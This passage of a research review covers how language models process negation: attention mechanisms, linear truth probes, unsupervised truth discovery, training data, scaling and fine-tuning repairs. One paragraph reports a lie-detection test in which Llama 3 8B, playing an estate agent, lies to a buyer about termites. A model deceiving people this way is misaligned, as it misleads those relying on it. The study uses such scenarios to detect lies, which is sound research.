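All four methods taught the model to avoid its original answer, but ALiT had the smallest side effects. A model trained to imitate alternative answers kept giving the same few answers. The other two methods often produced answers of the wrong kind, such as something other than a city when the question asked for a city. ALiT largely avoided both problems, though it made answers slightly less varied and slightly reduced the model's general ability. Accuracy on ordinary questions hardly changed.

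It is less clear whether ALiT fixed the problem of favourite answers. The paper reports that the trained model changed 67% of its answers when the original answer differed from the favourite and 40% when the two were the same. These figures can't be right if they cover the same questions as the table, because their combined rate could be at most 67%, while the table gives 85% or more. The researchers also trained only one model, and they measured whether it changed its answer to a suitable kind of thing, not whether the new answer was true.

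### An overriding shortcut or a weak correction

The two teams agree on much of the process. In both accounts, information about "not" first reaches nearby words in the prompt and then, in the middle layers, moves to the last token. There it raises the scores of some answers and lowers the scores of others, and it has an effect even when the model answers wrongly.

Zhou and colleagues attribute the model's failures to a separate shortcut that overrides the negation in the later layers, while Yoon and colleagues attribute them to the negation process itself, which can be too weak or can promote the wrong answer. They could both be partly right. An attention head that retrieves "Madrid" from "Spain" is useful for an ordinary question but becomes a harmful shortcut when "not" fails to suppress it. The heads that Zhou and colleagues call shortcuts may therefore be the same ones that Yoon and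 colleagues found were not suppressed enough.

If so, retrieval heads can't be the only shortcuts. In Llama 3.1 8B, disabling all late attention reduced the error rate on Zhou and colleagues' negated prompts from 49.5% to 32.2%. When Yoon and colleagues blocked only what five retrieval heads collected from the relevant words, the post-trained version of the same model still gave the same answer 97% of the time. The experiments used different prompts, so the comparison is rough. Disabling late attention on the questions about capitals would be a better test.

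The teams also differ on how a model arrives at the alternative. Zhou and colleagues found ideas that fitted the negated phrase, such as "solid" for "not a gas". Yoon and colleagues found a default answer that hardly depended on what the question ruled out. The prompts may explain the difference, because "not a gas" suggests "solid" or "liquid", but "not the capital of Spain" doesn't suggest any particular city.

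Suppression may also matter more than Zhou and colleagues' results suggest. When Yoon and colleagues doubled the response of the neurons that seemed to promote alternatives, the original answer's probability fell steeply and the alternative's fell slightly, so the alternative became more likely relative to the original answer mainly because the original answer's probability fell more.

### Completing a sentence and judging it

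These experiments cover open models with 1 to 12 billion parameters. Outside researchers can't examine the activations of GPT-5.6 Luna or Claude Sonnet 5 in this way, so it is unknown whether those models give the same answer to a statement and its negation for the same reasons. The prompts are mostly short and contain an explicit negative word, so the experiments leave out words such as "seldom" and "nobody".

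Results from such prompts don't always carry over to other text. *Interpreting Negation in GPT-2* (Al Mofael, Kuhn and colleagues, 2026) identified a few attention heads that seemed important for negation in a small model from 2019. Disabling them weakened the model's response to negation on the researchers' own sentences, but slightly strengthened it on an independent set.

The task also differs from the one in which double agreement occurs, which is judging whether a statement is true. To complete "An animal that is not an amphibian is a", a model has to replace one answer with another. When asked whether it is true that Madrid is not the capital of Spain, the model has to combine its stored information about Madrid with the "not" and answer "no", and making "Madrid" less likely doesn't help with that. The closest internal evidence on this second task comes from studies of whether a model's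 activations differ between true and false statements.

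## How true and false statements are represented inside a model

If a model combines "not" with the facts it has learned, its activations should differ between true and false sentences, whether or not they contain a negation. Researchers have found such a difference in the later layers of several open models. In earlier layers, the most prominent difference is between sentences that would be true without their "not" and sentences that would be false without it.

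### Reading truth from activations

A probe is a small classifier that researchers train on a model's activations. To build one for truth, they give the model labelled statements, such as "The moon orbits around the Earth" (true) and "The giant anteater is a fish" (false). They record the activations in one layer and adjust the probe, but not the language model, until the probe's output matches the labels as well as possible.

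Most of these probes are linear, which means that they multiply each activation by a weight and add up the results:

score = w₁a₁ + w₂a₂ + … + b

A linear probe scores a statement by multiplying each of the model's activations at one layer by a weight and adding the products. For Llama 3 8B, the sum has 4,096 products. A positive score means "true". The weights define a direction in activation space, called a truth direction if true statements score higher along it than false ones. Probes are usually evaluated by AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen true statement scores higher than a randomly chosen false one. The AUC is 1 for a perfect probe, 0.5 for guessing and 0 for a probe that scores every false statement above every true one.

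Researchers usually read the activations at the full stop. Information in these models flows only forwards, so the activations there can carry information from the whole sentence. Marks and Tegmark (2023), in *The Geometry of Truth*, checked that Llama 2 13B uses this information when judging whether a statement is true. They gave it the false sentence "The city of Chicago is in Canada", asked whether it was true, and replaced some of its activations with those from the true sentence "The city of Toronto is in Canada". The model's answer moved towards "TRUE" when they replaced the activations at the city's name, and also when they replaced those at the end of the statement, where both sentences have the same words.

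A probe might in principle learn to classify statements as true or false from traces of their words, without using anything the model learned. To test this, Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Probing the Geometry of Truth*, gave Llama 3.1 8B random weights and trained four kinds of probe on its activations for statements about animals. The probes' AUCs were between 0.50 and 0.58, compared with 1.0 when the model had its real weights. The information the probes use must therefore come from the model's training.

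One possible reason that learning to predict the next word produces a truth direction is that true statements tend to appear near other true statements, and false ones near other false ones. A model that distinguishes the two kinds of text can better predict what comes next. Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues (2025), in *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models*, trained a one-layer model on artificial text with this property. The model memorised individual facts quickly and learned to separate true from false statements only much later.

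### Searching for truth without labels

Labels limit a probe to questions that people can already answer. Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, tried to do without them by using the logic of negation. They assumed that a truth direction would give a statement and its negation probabilities that sum to one, and that few other directions would. Their method, contrast-consistent search, has four steps:

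1. Turn each question into two texts, such as "Are cats mammals? Yes" and "Are cats mammals? No".
2. Record the activations for both texts. Subtract the average for all the "yes" texts from each "yes" text, and do the same for the "no" texts, so that the probe can't simply detect the last word.
3. Use a linear probe to turn the activations into two probabilities, p⁺ that the "yes" text is true and p⁻ that the "no" text is true.
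4. Adjust the probe to make the following loss as small as possible, averaged over all the questions.

loss = [p⁺ − (1 − p⁻)]² + min(p⁺, p⁻)²

The first term penalises incoherence by squaring the gap between p⁺ + p⁻ and one. A probe trained on this term alone could assign 0.5 to every text. The second term penalises hesitation and is zero whenever at least one of the two probabilities is zero. With only this term, the probe could give both texts a probability of zero, which is double rejection. Both terms are zero only when one probability is 1 and the other is 0.

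To answer a question, the method averages p⁺ and 1 − p⁻. Huang and colleagues estimate a model's judgement from a negation pair in the same way. Across five models and ten sets of questions, the probes were right 71.2% of the time, compared with 67.2% for the models' own answers after an adjustment that made them choose each answer equally often. Probes trained with labels reached 83.7%.

Burns and colleagues also tried to mislead the models by starting the prompt with several wrongly answered questions. This had little effect on most models' accuracy, but UnifiedQA's fell from 80.4% to 70.9%. The probe's accuracy on UnifiedQA rose slightly, from 82.1% to 83.8%, which suggests that the model's activations still distinguished right answers from wrong ones.

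However, swapping p⁺ and p⁻ leaves the loss unchanged, so the method sorts the answers into two groups without showing which group is true. Burns and colleagues decided which group to call true by choosing the option that gave the higher accuracy, though they also describe how one could identify the true group without labels.

### Why coherence does not pick out truth

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023), in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, proved that truth and falsehood are far from the only candidates. Any yes-or-no property of the questions can satisfy the loss perfectly. Let h be 1 for questions that have the property and 0 for the rest, and suppose that a probe gives p⁺ = h and p⁻ = 1 − h. The first term of the loss is then

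[h − (1 − (1 − h))]² = [h − h]² = 0

The second term is min(h, 1 − h)², which is also 0, because one of h and 1 − h is always 0. So the loss is as low as it can be, and the average of p⁺ and 1 − p⁻ is h.

For example, the probe might detect whether a question has an even number of letters. It would accept "yes" and reject "no" for every question that does, and do the opposite for the others. It would accept exactly one answer to each question, but which one it accepts would not depend on which is true. The loss requires only that the probe's output flips when the answer changes from "yes" to "no", and many properties other than truth meet this requirement.

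The proof shows that such probes can exist, but not that they can be linear or that training will find them, so Farquhar and colleagues also ran experiments. They took film reviews, paired each with the labels "positive" and "negative", and recorded activations from Chinchilla, a Google DeepMind model with 70 billion parameters. The method classified the reviews well. The researchers then added "Banana" to a random half of the prompts and "Shed" to the other half. Accuracy on the reviews fell to 50%, and many of the probes instead separated the "Banana" prompts from the "Shed" prompts perfectly.

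People mention opinions in real prompts, and these can mislead a probe. When the prompt called Alice an expert and reported that she thought a review was positive or negative, the probes learned to predict Alice's opinion instead of the content of the review. (In a model with post-training, the effect was equally clear only when Alice repeated her opinion emphatically.) Such a probe passes the test of coherence while tracking what somebody in the text believes. It therefore couldn't show whether a sycophantic model represents the right answer when it agrees with a user who is wrong.

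Coherence may not have contributed much to the original results either. Farquhar and colleagues cite a calculation that a simpler method, which looks for the direction along which the pairs differ most, was about 97% as effective. Both methods seem to find whatever is most prominent in the activations, which was often the right answer in the questions that Burns and colleagues used.

### Probes that label negations backwards

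A similar problem arises even with labels if the labeled statements are all affirmative. In *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*, Levinstein and Herrmann (2023) trained probes on LLaMA 30b, an early Meta model. The probes were small neural networks, a design that Azaria and Mitchell had introduced. After training on affirmative statements about animals, cities and other topics, the probes judged affirmative scientific statements quite well but did worse than chance on negated ones, such as "The earth doesn't orbit the sun".

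| Layer | Scientific facts | Negated facts | Negated facts, after further training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 52 | 81.0% | 37.3% | 60.1% |
| 56 | 82.1% | 37.3% | 56.8% |
| Last | 82.6% | 40.8% | 52.6% |

A probe that ignored "not" would get a negated fact right only when it got the affirmative version wrong, so it would score about 18%. These probes scored higher than that but worse than guessing. Levinstein and Herrmann concluded that the probes had learned a feature that correlates with truth in affirmative statements but not in general. Adding the affirmative versions of the facts and 550 negated statements about companies to the training data helped only a little (last column).

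Marks and Tegmark suggest that the feature might be how closely the words in a statement are associated. "Paris" and "France" are closely associated, so a probe that detects the association will be right about "Paris is in France" and wrong about "Paris is not in France". The probability of the text could mislead a probe in the same way. For statements about cities, the probability Llama 2 70B assigned to a statement had a correlation of 0.85 with its truth. For the negated versions, the correlation was −0.63, because the model assigns France the highest probability of any country after "The city of Paris is not in".

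One remedy is to train the probe on statements together with their negations. Association then predicts the label correctly only half the time, so the probe has to rely on something else. Probes trained this way did better on negated statements about a different topic, the meanings of Spanish words. Training on opposites without "not" also worked in the larger models. In Llama 2 13B and 70B, probes trained on statements that one number is larger or smaller than another judged more than 95% of statements about Spanish words correctly.

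This conflicts with Levinstein and Herrmann's result less than it seems to. Their 550 negations made up only about 3% of the training data, and association still gave the right label for nearly all the other statements. Training mostly on such statements does little to make a probe track truth rather than association.

Marks and Tegmark also tested whether the direction affects the model's answers. They added it to the activations of false statements about Spanish words, subtracted it from those of true ones, and asked the model to judge each statement. On their scale, 0 means no effect and 1 means that the model judges false statements to be true as confidently as it does true ones, or the reverse. In Llama 2 13B, the direction from statements about cities and their negations scored 0.85 for making the model judge false statements true and 0.97 for the reverse. However, a direction can change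 a model's verdicts without representing truth well. One taken from likely and unlikely text classified statements poorly but still scored 0.70 and 0.54.

### Two components, one of them blind to "not"

Bürger, Hamprecht and Nadler (2024), in *Truth is Universal*, explained the backwards probes by splitting truth into two components. They describe the activations for a statement as

activations ≈ μ + tG + tsP

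Here μ is the average for statements with the same topic and polarity. The truth value t is +1 for true statements and −1 for false ones, and the polarity s is +1 for affirmative statements and −1 for negated ones. G is a general truth direction, which points from false to true for both polarities. P is a direction along which true statements score higher than false ones if they are affirmative, but lower if they are negated.

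The product ts is the truth value a sentence would have without its "not". It is +1 for both "Paris is in France" (true and affirmative) and "Paris is not in France" (false and negated), and −1 for the same two sentences about Spain. A probe along P would therefore give a statement and its negation the same score.

An example with two numbers instead of 4,096 shows how a probe ends up close to P. The first number is the position along G, and the second is the position along P, where the differences are larger.

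| Statement | Position | Score along (0.3, 1) | Score along (1, 0) |
|---|---|---|---|
| True: "Paris is in France" | (0.3, 1) | 0.09 + 1 = 1.09 | 0.3 |
| False: "Paris is in Spain" | (−0.3, −1) | −0.09 − 1 = −1.09 | −0.3 |
| True: "Paris is not in Spain" | (0.3, −1) | 0.09 − 1 = −0.91 | 0.3 |
| False: "Paris is not in France" | (−0.3, 1) | −0.09 + 1 = 0.91 | −0.3 |

Someone who has only the two affirmative statements will naturally choose the direction from the false one to the true one, (0.3, 1). This direction separates them widely but labels both negations backwards. The direction (1, 0) labels all four statements correctly, though with smaller margins, and someone would need the negations to see that it is the better choice.

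More generally, let g and q be the distances of the statements from the centre along G and P. A probe trained on affirmative statements then gives a true negation a score of g² − q². The probe gets negations backwards if q is larger, can't separate true ones from false ones if g and q are equal, and gets them right if g is larger. This fits a pattern Marks and Tegmark saw in Llama 2 13B. The direction that separated true from false city statements was opposite to the direction for their negations in the early layers, then at right angles to it, and finally aligned with it.

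Bürger and colleagues tested the two directions on layer 12 of Llama 3 8B. They estimated G and P from statements about five topics, then used each direction to classify statements about a sixth. G was accurate for both polarities, while P was accurate for affirmative statements and wrong about nearly all negated ones. True and false comparisons, such as "Fifty-one is smaller than sixty-two", differed only along G, as if they had no polarity. Sentences with "and" or "or" did not require a third major component, though a classifier based on G classified only 75% of them correctly.

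The same classifier did much better on lies. In one of 52 scenarios, Llama 3 8B played an estate agent who needed to sell a house with termites, and it told a buyer that it knew of no bug issues. The classifier correctly sorted 95% of 104 clear lies and truthful replies, compared with 79% for an ordinary linear probe.

G also shows that the model has done some work with the word "not". Nguyen and colleagues, who added and removed negations in translations, found that their probes could read a sentence's polarity from the middle layers with perfect accuracy. A program that had both the polarity s and the product ts could multiply them to get t. But a linear probe can only add, and no weighted sum of s and ts will do:

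score = w₁s + w₂ts + b

Suppose a model represents whether a claim is true separately from whether the statement negates it. A linear probe's score for the statement is then a constant b plus two terms, one that changes sign with the truth of the claim and one that changes sign with negation. The scores of a true affirmation and a true negation add up to 2b, because the other terms cancel, and so do the scores of a false affirmation and a false negation. To give true statements positive scores and false ones negative scores, the probe would need the first total to be positive and the second negative, which is impossible because they are equal. So if one linear probe separates true from false for both affirmations and negations, the model must already have combined the "not" with the claim.

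### From two directions to one

Bürger and colleagues' main results come from a single layer. *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (Poulis, Crovella and Terzi, 2026) repeated the analysis in every layer of four small models, chiefly Llama 3.1 8B, which has 32 layers. Probes trained on affirmative statements about cities were nearly perfect on similar statements from layer 4 onwards. Between layers 4 and 10, their AUC on negated statements was close to 0 (guessing would give 0.5), so reversing their labels would have made them almost perfect.

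G replaced P as the larger component as the model processed the sentence. In layer 7, P accounted for about 38% of the variation related to truth and G for about 10%. In layer 12, each accounted for about 33%. By layer 16, G accounted for more than P, whose share was shrinking, and the probes trained on affirmative statements now worked on negated ones too. The calculation with g² − q² predicts this sequence. Poulis and colleagues conclude that the two-dimensional structure is a stage in the model's processing, which Bürger and colleagues observed partway through.

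The early layers seem to represent whether Paris is associated with France, and the middle layers seem to process the "not". A reversed probe result in layer 7 is therefore not evidence that the model will answer wrongly, because the later layers have not yet run.

Depth doesn't explain everything, though. Levinstein and Herrmann read activations from the last nine layers of LLaMA 30b, where the reversal should already have ended. Their results may also differ because they used an older model, nonlinear probes, and statements that Marks and Tegmark describe as confusing, but nobody has tested these explanations separately.

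The truth direction also depends on what the prompt asks. Most probe studies give the model a bare statement, whereas double agreement occurs when someone asks a question. Poulis and colleagues put "Is the following correct?" before each statement and "Answer:" after it. For simple facts, the resulting truth directions were almost at right angles to those from bare statements, and in some layers probes trained on bare statements did much worse, including on negated statements. *Truth-value judgment in language models* (2024) found that sentences placed before a statement also often shifted a probe's output, even when they were irrelevant to its truth.

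The probes failed to generalize to harder statements. One task used sentences such as "Exactly 2 of the following cities are in Germany", followed by a list of five cities. Probes trained on this task reached an AUC of about 0.82, but probes trained on lists of two cities reached only 0.57 on the longer lists, close to the 0.5 expected by chance. In Llama 3.1 8B, then, a single truth direction works for facts the model can recall, with or without "not", but not for facts it has to work out.

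### Larger and smaller models

Bao and colleagues argue that Levinstein and Herrmann attributed a weakness of the model to the probes. Bao's team trained probes in eight Llama models on affirmative statements about six topics, then tested the probes on the negated versions.

| Model | Topics on which probes transferred to negations |
|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 0 of 6 |
| Llama 2 13B | 4 of 6 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 4 of 6 |
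| Llama 3.1 70B | 5 of 6 |
| Llama 3.1 70B, post-trained | 6 of 6 |

The post-trained versions of the three smaller models had the same results as the originals. The type of probe made little difference in the more capable models, which supports the view that the models, rather than the probes, limited the results.

But Bao and colleagues count any AUC above 0.5 as a success, which is lenient, and they examined only one layer of each model. For Llama 3.1 8B they used layer 12, where Poulis and colleagues found the two components equally strong. The same model might well have succeeded on more topics a few layers later. The table could mean that more capable models represent truth more consistently, or that they reach the same representation at a relatively earlier layer.

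*The Anatomy of a Truth Direction* (Vicidomini, 2026) reports a general truth direction even in a very small model, Qwen2.5 1.5B, which is about a fifth the size of Llama 3.1 8B. In a layer halfway through the model, a direction fitted to affirmative statements had an AUC of 0.981 on new affirmative statements but 0.079 on negated ones. The general direction in the same layer had an AUC of 0.954 on the negated statements. A researcher who trained only on affirmative statements would therefore have missed the model's information about whether negated statements were true.

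Vicidomini also looked for the most prominent direction in the differences between true and false statements, using pairs of both polarities without marking which were negated. This direction was much closer to P (a similarity of 0.959) than to G (0.157). The result makes Farquhar and colleagues' objection more pressing, because if a method without labels picks out whatever is most prominent, then in this layer it will pick out the direction that is insensitive to "not".

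The general direction also works in a larger and newer model. *Social Priors* (2026) fitted it to Qwen3 32B and measured an AUC of 1.0 both within affirmative statements and within negated ones. The direction remained accurate in versions of the model with further training, with AUCs of 0.94 to 1.00 on new statements.

### When the activations are right and the answer is wrong

A probe can find information that the model doesn't use. Checking whether this happens with negation requires comparing the probe's results with the model's own answers to the same questions. *Represented but misread* (Laubrock, 2026) makes this comparison for statements with and without "not" in six open models, before and after post-training. The probes identified true statements perfectly or almost perfectly in every model. Before post-training, several models still gave poor answers about negated statements, and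 post-training fixed this.

Laubrock then swapped activations between the two versions of four models to find where the repair took place. From the middle layers onwards, it came from activations at the words after the statement, which include the question. In lower layers, activations at the statement itself also contributed, strongly in one model. Post-training therefore seems to have mostly changed how these models turned their representations into answers, and to a smaller extent the representations themselves.

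Post-training doesn't always narrow the gap between what probes can detect inside a model and what the model answers. When Laubrock asked the same models whether German texts were written by a person or an AI, probes again separated the human and AI texts well. The models' answers did not separate them well, and on average post-training made the answers slightly worse at telling the texts apart.

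The two components explain why so many probes failed on negated statements, and why using later layers or different training data fixed this. They explain less about double agreement. A model that answered from P would ignore negation. This could be happening in models such as Llama 2 7B, where no probe transferred, but nobody has traced its answers to P. The models that Laubrock studied answered wrongly even though their activations separated true negations from false ones. Jang and colleagues' models showed a similar gap when the question contained "incorrect". When such a model accepts both "Paris is in France" and "Paris is not in France", its activations may represent the second sentence as false even though it answers "yes".

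## Training data, model size and attempts at repair

Models learn what "not" does from text, so researchers often attribute errors with negation to the training data. They suggest that negated sentences are too rare, that a sentence and its negation are surrounded by nearly the same words, and that people deny only certain things. Researchers have measured how rare negation is, but the rest of the explanation is partly conjecture.

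### How often people write "not"

In *An Analysis of Natural Language Inference Benchmarks through the Lens of Negation* (2020), Hossain, Kovatchev and colleagues used a program that detects negative words to count negations in several large collections of English text.

| Text | Sentences with a negation |
|---|---|
| Written conversations | 29.9% |
| Film reviews | 29.0% |
| Books | 28.5% |
| Spoken conversations | 27.4% |
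| Book reviews | 22.6% |
| Wikipedia | 8.7% |

The program had learned from stories by Arthur Conan Doyle, annotated so that words such as "impossible" and "careless" count as negations. Sentences containing the word "not" are therefore rarer than the sentences it marks as negated.

Negated sentences are a minority, but they are not rare. PaLM, a Google model from 2022, was trained on 780 billion tokens. If only one sentence in ten contained a negation, the training data would still have included billions of negated sentences. The low figure for Wikipedia may matter more, because many tests of negation use the kind of fact that models learn from encyclopedias.

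### Negations that make no difference

A model learns little about negation from examples whose answers would be the same without it. Hossain, Chinnappa and Blanco (2022), in *An Analysis of Negation in Natural Language Understanding Corpora*, looked for such examples in popular labelled datasets. In a CommonsenseQA question about where a teacher "doesn't tolerate noise during a test", the answer is "classroom" with or without the negation. In that dataset, 45% of the negations made no difference to the right answer. In five of the other datasets, at least 95% made no difference.

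They then trained RoBERTa, a 2019 relative of BERT, on each collection. On one task, deciding whether a text answers a question, it scored almost as well on examples with a negation (0.91 out of 1) as on examples without one (0.93). Among the examples with a negation, though, it scored 0.92 where the negation made no difference and only 0.67 where it did.

Irrelevant negations in the training data don't fully explain such drops in score. RoBERTa's score fell by 24% on CommonsenseQA and by 21% on a collection in which 97% of the negations were irrelevant. If irrelevance were the main cause, the second drop should have been much larger.

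The earlier study is a better test of whether models mishandle negation because it is rare in their training data. It used natural language inference, in which a model decides whether one text implies another, contradicts it or does neither. In MNLI, a large collection of such pairs, 22.6% of the sentences contain a negation, about the same share as in ordinary English. Hossain and colleagues added "not" to the main verb of one or both texts in pairs from MNLI. Three models trained on MNLI scored 83–88% on ordinary pairs but only 64–67% on the new ones, so a normal share of negations in the training data was not enough to prevent the errors.

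Models can also learn a misleading shortcut from labelled examples. People paid to write a contradiction often just add "not", so a model can learn to treat negative words as a sign of contradiction. The 2020 study cites an experiment in which adding negative words to the second text cut accuracy to almost zero when the right answer was not "contradiction". This is only a guess, but Flan-T5 may call nearly every negated sentence false because it learned this shortcut.

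All of these figures come from labelled datasets. None of the studies measured how often "not" matters for predicting the next word in ordinary text, the task from which models learn most.

### Words that keep the same company

"Hot" and "cold" both appear before "water" and "weather". A model that learns what words mean from their neighbours may therefore represent these two words as similar, although they are opposites. The same could happen to "developed by" and "not developed by". BERT's three most likely completions of "iOS is developed by" were Apple, Google and Microsoft, and it gave them nearly the same probabilities after "iOS is not developed by".

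Truong, Baldwin and colleagues (2023), in *Language models are not naysayers*, asked models whether pairs of words were synonyms or antonyms. The GPT-Neo models, which had no post-training, did no better than chance at any size up to 6 billion parameters. In earlier work, BERT had reached 92.5% after training on labelled pairs. The researchers conclude that predicting the next word doesn't teach models to tell synonyms from antonyms. But a model without post-training may also fail because it doesn't follow the question.

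Learning from context evidently preserves the difference between a phrase and its negation, so the argument can't be right in its strongest form. Small models without post-training nearly always shift their scores in the right direction when "not" appears, and their middle layers encode almost perfectly whether a word is negated. The difference may still be small compared with everything the phrase and its negation have in common.

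### What people bother to deny

The false claims that people deny in writing are a skewed sample of all false claims. Someone might write that Sydney is not the capital of Australia, because readers may think it is, but hardly anyone has a reason to write that Madrid is not the capital of Peru.

*Pragmatic factors in image description* (2016) offers some evidence that negations depend on the writer's expectations. It examined two collections in which five people had described each photograph. Of the photographs with at least one negated description, 86% in one collection and 72% in the other had exactly one. If the content of the photographs had prompted the negations, more of the five people should have used one.

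Negated statements also tend to imply affirmative ones. *A Question-Answer Driven Approach to Reveal Affirmative Interpretations from Verbal Negations* (2022) interprets "Most plastics do not form crystals" as implying that a few do. A passage containing this sentence may well then discuss crystals, so a model that ignored "not" would often predict the next words quite well.

The idea that this skew causes models' errors is conjecture. If it does, models should handle denials of common misconceptions better than denials of far-fetched claims, such as "Bills are never part of human bodies", but none of these studies tested that. One earlier result also fits the idea poorly. Llama 2 70B gave France the highest probability of any country after "The city of Paris is not in", although people rarely have a reason to deny that Paris is in France.

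### Larger models that did worse

Early studies found that larger models handled negation no better than smaller ones, and sometimes worse. This suggests that a shortage of useful examples isn't the whole problem, since larger models usually learn more from the same text. Truong and colleagues had models complete sentences such as "An expectorant isn't a type of" and measured the share of probability among their top guesses that went to known false answers, such as "medicine". The smallest GPT-Neo model, with 125 million parameters, made the fewest errors. On this measure, where lower is better, the 6-billion-parameter model scored 0.083 and GPT-3, which has 175 billion parameters, scored 0.172. On inference tests with negation, size made almost no difference within the GPT-Neo family.

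The small models probably avoided some mistakes because they had learned less. For example, a model that hasn't learned about expectorants can't easily make the mistake of calling one a medicine.

Zhang, Yasunaga and colleagues (2023), in *Beyond Positive Scaling*, worked this idea out with NeQA, a set of 1,718 negated questions with two options each. They argue that answering one takes two skills, knowing the answer to the original question and reversing it because of the negation. Suppose that a model knows the original answer with probability q and reverses its choice with probability u, and that the two are independent. It is right if it knows the answer and reverses it, or if it does neither:

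accuracy = uq + (1 − u)(1 − q) = ½ + ½(2u − 1)(2q − 1)

Learning more facts lowers accuracy when u is below one half, because the first bracket is then negative, and raises it when u is above one half. For example, a small model with q = 0.55 and u = 0.1 scores 46%, a medium one with q = 0.8 and u = 0.2 scores 32%, and a large one with q = 0.95 and u = 0.9 scores 86%. Researchers call this fall and then rise in accuracy with model size U-shaped scaling.

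In separate tests of GPT-3 models, Zhang and colleagues found that knowledge of the original answers rose steadily with model size, while the ability to tell negated questions from ordinary ones stayed low in smaller models and rose sharply in larger ones. When models answered directly, accuracy on NeQA fell with size in three of four model families. When they were given worked examples that included reasoning, accuracy rose with size in all four.

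The trends may look cleaner than they are. Zhang and colleagues used only 100 questions, drawn from groups on which larger models did better than smaller ones when the negation was removed. On such questions, any model that ignored "not" was bound to get worse as it grew. Some of the questions are also strange, such as "Child does not want?", which has "marriage" as the right answer and "love" as the wrong one.

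### The turn upwards

Wei, Kim and colleagues had already tested a larger range of sizes with PaLM in *Inverse scaling can become U-shaped* (2022). The table shows PaLM's accuracy on NeQA, where guessing gives 50%.

| Prompt | 1B | 8B | 62B | 540B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Question only | 43.7% | 46.3% | 29.0% | 40.0% |
| One example with its answer | 53.7% | 54.7% | 32.7% | 61.7% |
| The same example with reasoning | 53.7% | 52.7% | 69.3% | 89.0% |

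*Inverse Scaling* (2023) also notes that, given only the question, the largest model did better than the 62B model but worse than the smallest. Its accuracy was 40%, so it still chose the answer to the original question more often than not. A single example with reasoning raised its accuracy to 89%, so size had given it an ability that it usually didn't use unprompted.

A 2025 study found a clearer benefit from model size. In *Negation: A Pink Elephant in the Large Language Models' Room?*, Vrabcová, Kadlčík and colleagues gave nine open models a premise and asked separately whether a statement and its negation followed from it. Exactly one of the two followed, so a model that accepted both or rejected both made an error. The table shows how often this happened in English, with premises from Wikipedia (FEVER) and from photo captions (SNLI).

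| Model | FEVER, same answer to both | SNLI, same answer to both |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B | 35% | 38% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 10% | 23% |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 7% | 19% |
| Llama 3 3B | 26% | 19% |
| Llama 3 8B | 11% | 13% |
| Llama 3 70B | 5% | 8% |
| Mistral 12B | 12% | 13% |
| Mistral 22B | 9% | 33% |
| Mistral 123B | 9% | 19% |

The Qwen and Llama models improved with size on both sets. The Mistral models did not improve on the captions, and the 22B version did much worse than the 12B one. Across all nine models, the correlation between size and giving opposite answers was 0.82 on FEVER but only 0.27 on SNLI. In Czech, German and Ukrainian, the link with size was also stronger on the Wikipedia premises than on the captions.

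Vrabcová and colleagues present this as a challenge to Truong and colleagues' results, but the tests differ. Vrabcová and colleagues tested only models that had been through post-training, and the premise supplied the facts, so a small model could not gain an advantage from not knowing them. Truong and colleagues warned that their findings might not apply to newer models, after ChatGPT did well on a few of their hardest examples.

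The newest results fit the upward trend, with exceptions. In *How Do LLMs Change Predictions Under Negation?*, Gemma 3 models that had answered a question correctly gave the same answer to its negated version 61% of the time with 4 billion parameters, 53% with 12 billion and 37% with 27 billion. The larger models also answered more of the original questions correctly. On one reasoning benchmark, though, the 12B model repeated 50% of its correct answers and the 4B model only 34%. GPT-5.6 Luna also answered more of the original questions correctly than Gemma 3 27B, yet repeated more of those answers.

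Among the 46 open models that completed personality questionnaires, size was only weakly related to the strength of response bias. A larger model may therefore process "not" better and still be biased toward one answer.

### Post-training as a repair

Truong and colleagues found that post-training helped more than size. They compared GPT-3 with InstructGPT, a version trained to follow instructions. InstructGPT was more accurate on four of five inference tests, scoring 64% on one where GPT-3 scored 27%, but it was slightly worse at completing negated sentences. OpenAI did not disclose the training data, which may have included similar inference problems.

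Truong and colleagues also report that Flan-T5, with 11 billion parameters, beat GPT-3 on most of the inference tests, but in their published table it won on only two of the five, even with a prompt that mentioned negation. The comparison with InstructGPT is therefore the better evidence.

### Penalising false completions

Other repairs target negation directly. Hosseini, Hjelm and colleagues (2021), in *Understanding by Understanding Not*, trained BERT on pairs such as "Humans have a rational soul. Humans do not have a rational soul." They hid the last word and penalised the model for predicting "soul" there:

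loss = −log(1 − p)

Here p is the probability of the false completion. The loss is about 2.3 when p is 0.9 and about 0.1 when p is 0.1. The first sentence is necessary because a negated sentence from Wikipedia might be true, and the first sentence supplies the statement it contradicts. In other examples the second sentence repeated the first, and the model was trained to keep its original predictions.

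The share of negated prompts that BERT completed with a false answer fell from 9.0% to 3.9% on average across four sets of facts, and from 21.4% to 11.9% on the hardest set. Accuracy on ordinary prompts hardly changed.

But the penalty teaches a model which completions to avoid without teaching it what is true. After training, BERT's most likely completions of "Charles Nodier did not die in" were "vain", "error" and "doubt". These count as successes because none of them is "Paris", the city where he died.

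The benefit also carried over poorly to inference. On the negated pairs that Hossain and colleagues built from MNLI, accuracy rose only from 60.6% to 60.9%. On those from RTE, a much smaller collection, it rose from 65.5% to 74.5%, but always answering "no" would have scored 78.9%. Hosseini and colleagues suspect that long training on a large collection made the model forget what it had learned about negation. Adding more of the penalty to that training did not help.

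### Training on negated examples

Hossain and colleagues tried to fix the problem by adding negated pairs to the training data. They added 1,050 pairs for each collection and tested three models on the rest.

| Collection | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|
| RTE | 59–64% | 84–88% |
| SNLI | 43–53% | 69–75% |
| MNLI | 64% | 66–70% |

The new pairs made up only about 0.2% of the training data for both SNLI and MNLI, but accuracy rose by more than 20 points on SNLI and only slightly on MNLI. MNLI's longer and more varied texts are a more likely reason for its small gain than dilution of the new pairs. Examples that teach a model to handle "not" in captions may do little for conversation or fiction.

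*Making Language Models Robust Against Negation* (2025) proposes training that needs no labels. The model reads a sentence such as "The weather report showed sunny skies" and predicts whether the next one will contain a negation, as "But it didn't stay that way" does. Because people deny what others expect, the model has to learn which sentences create expectations that a writer might go on to deny. Predicting when a denial will come is a different task from judging whether it is true.

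### Training for consistent answers

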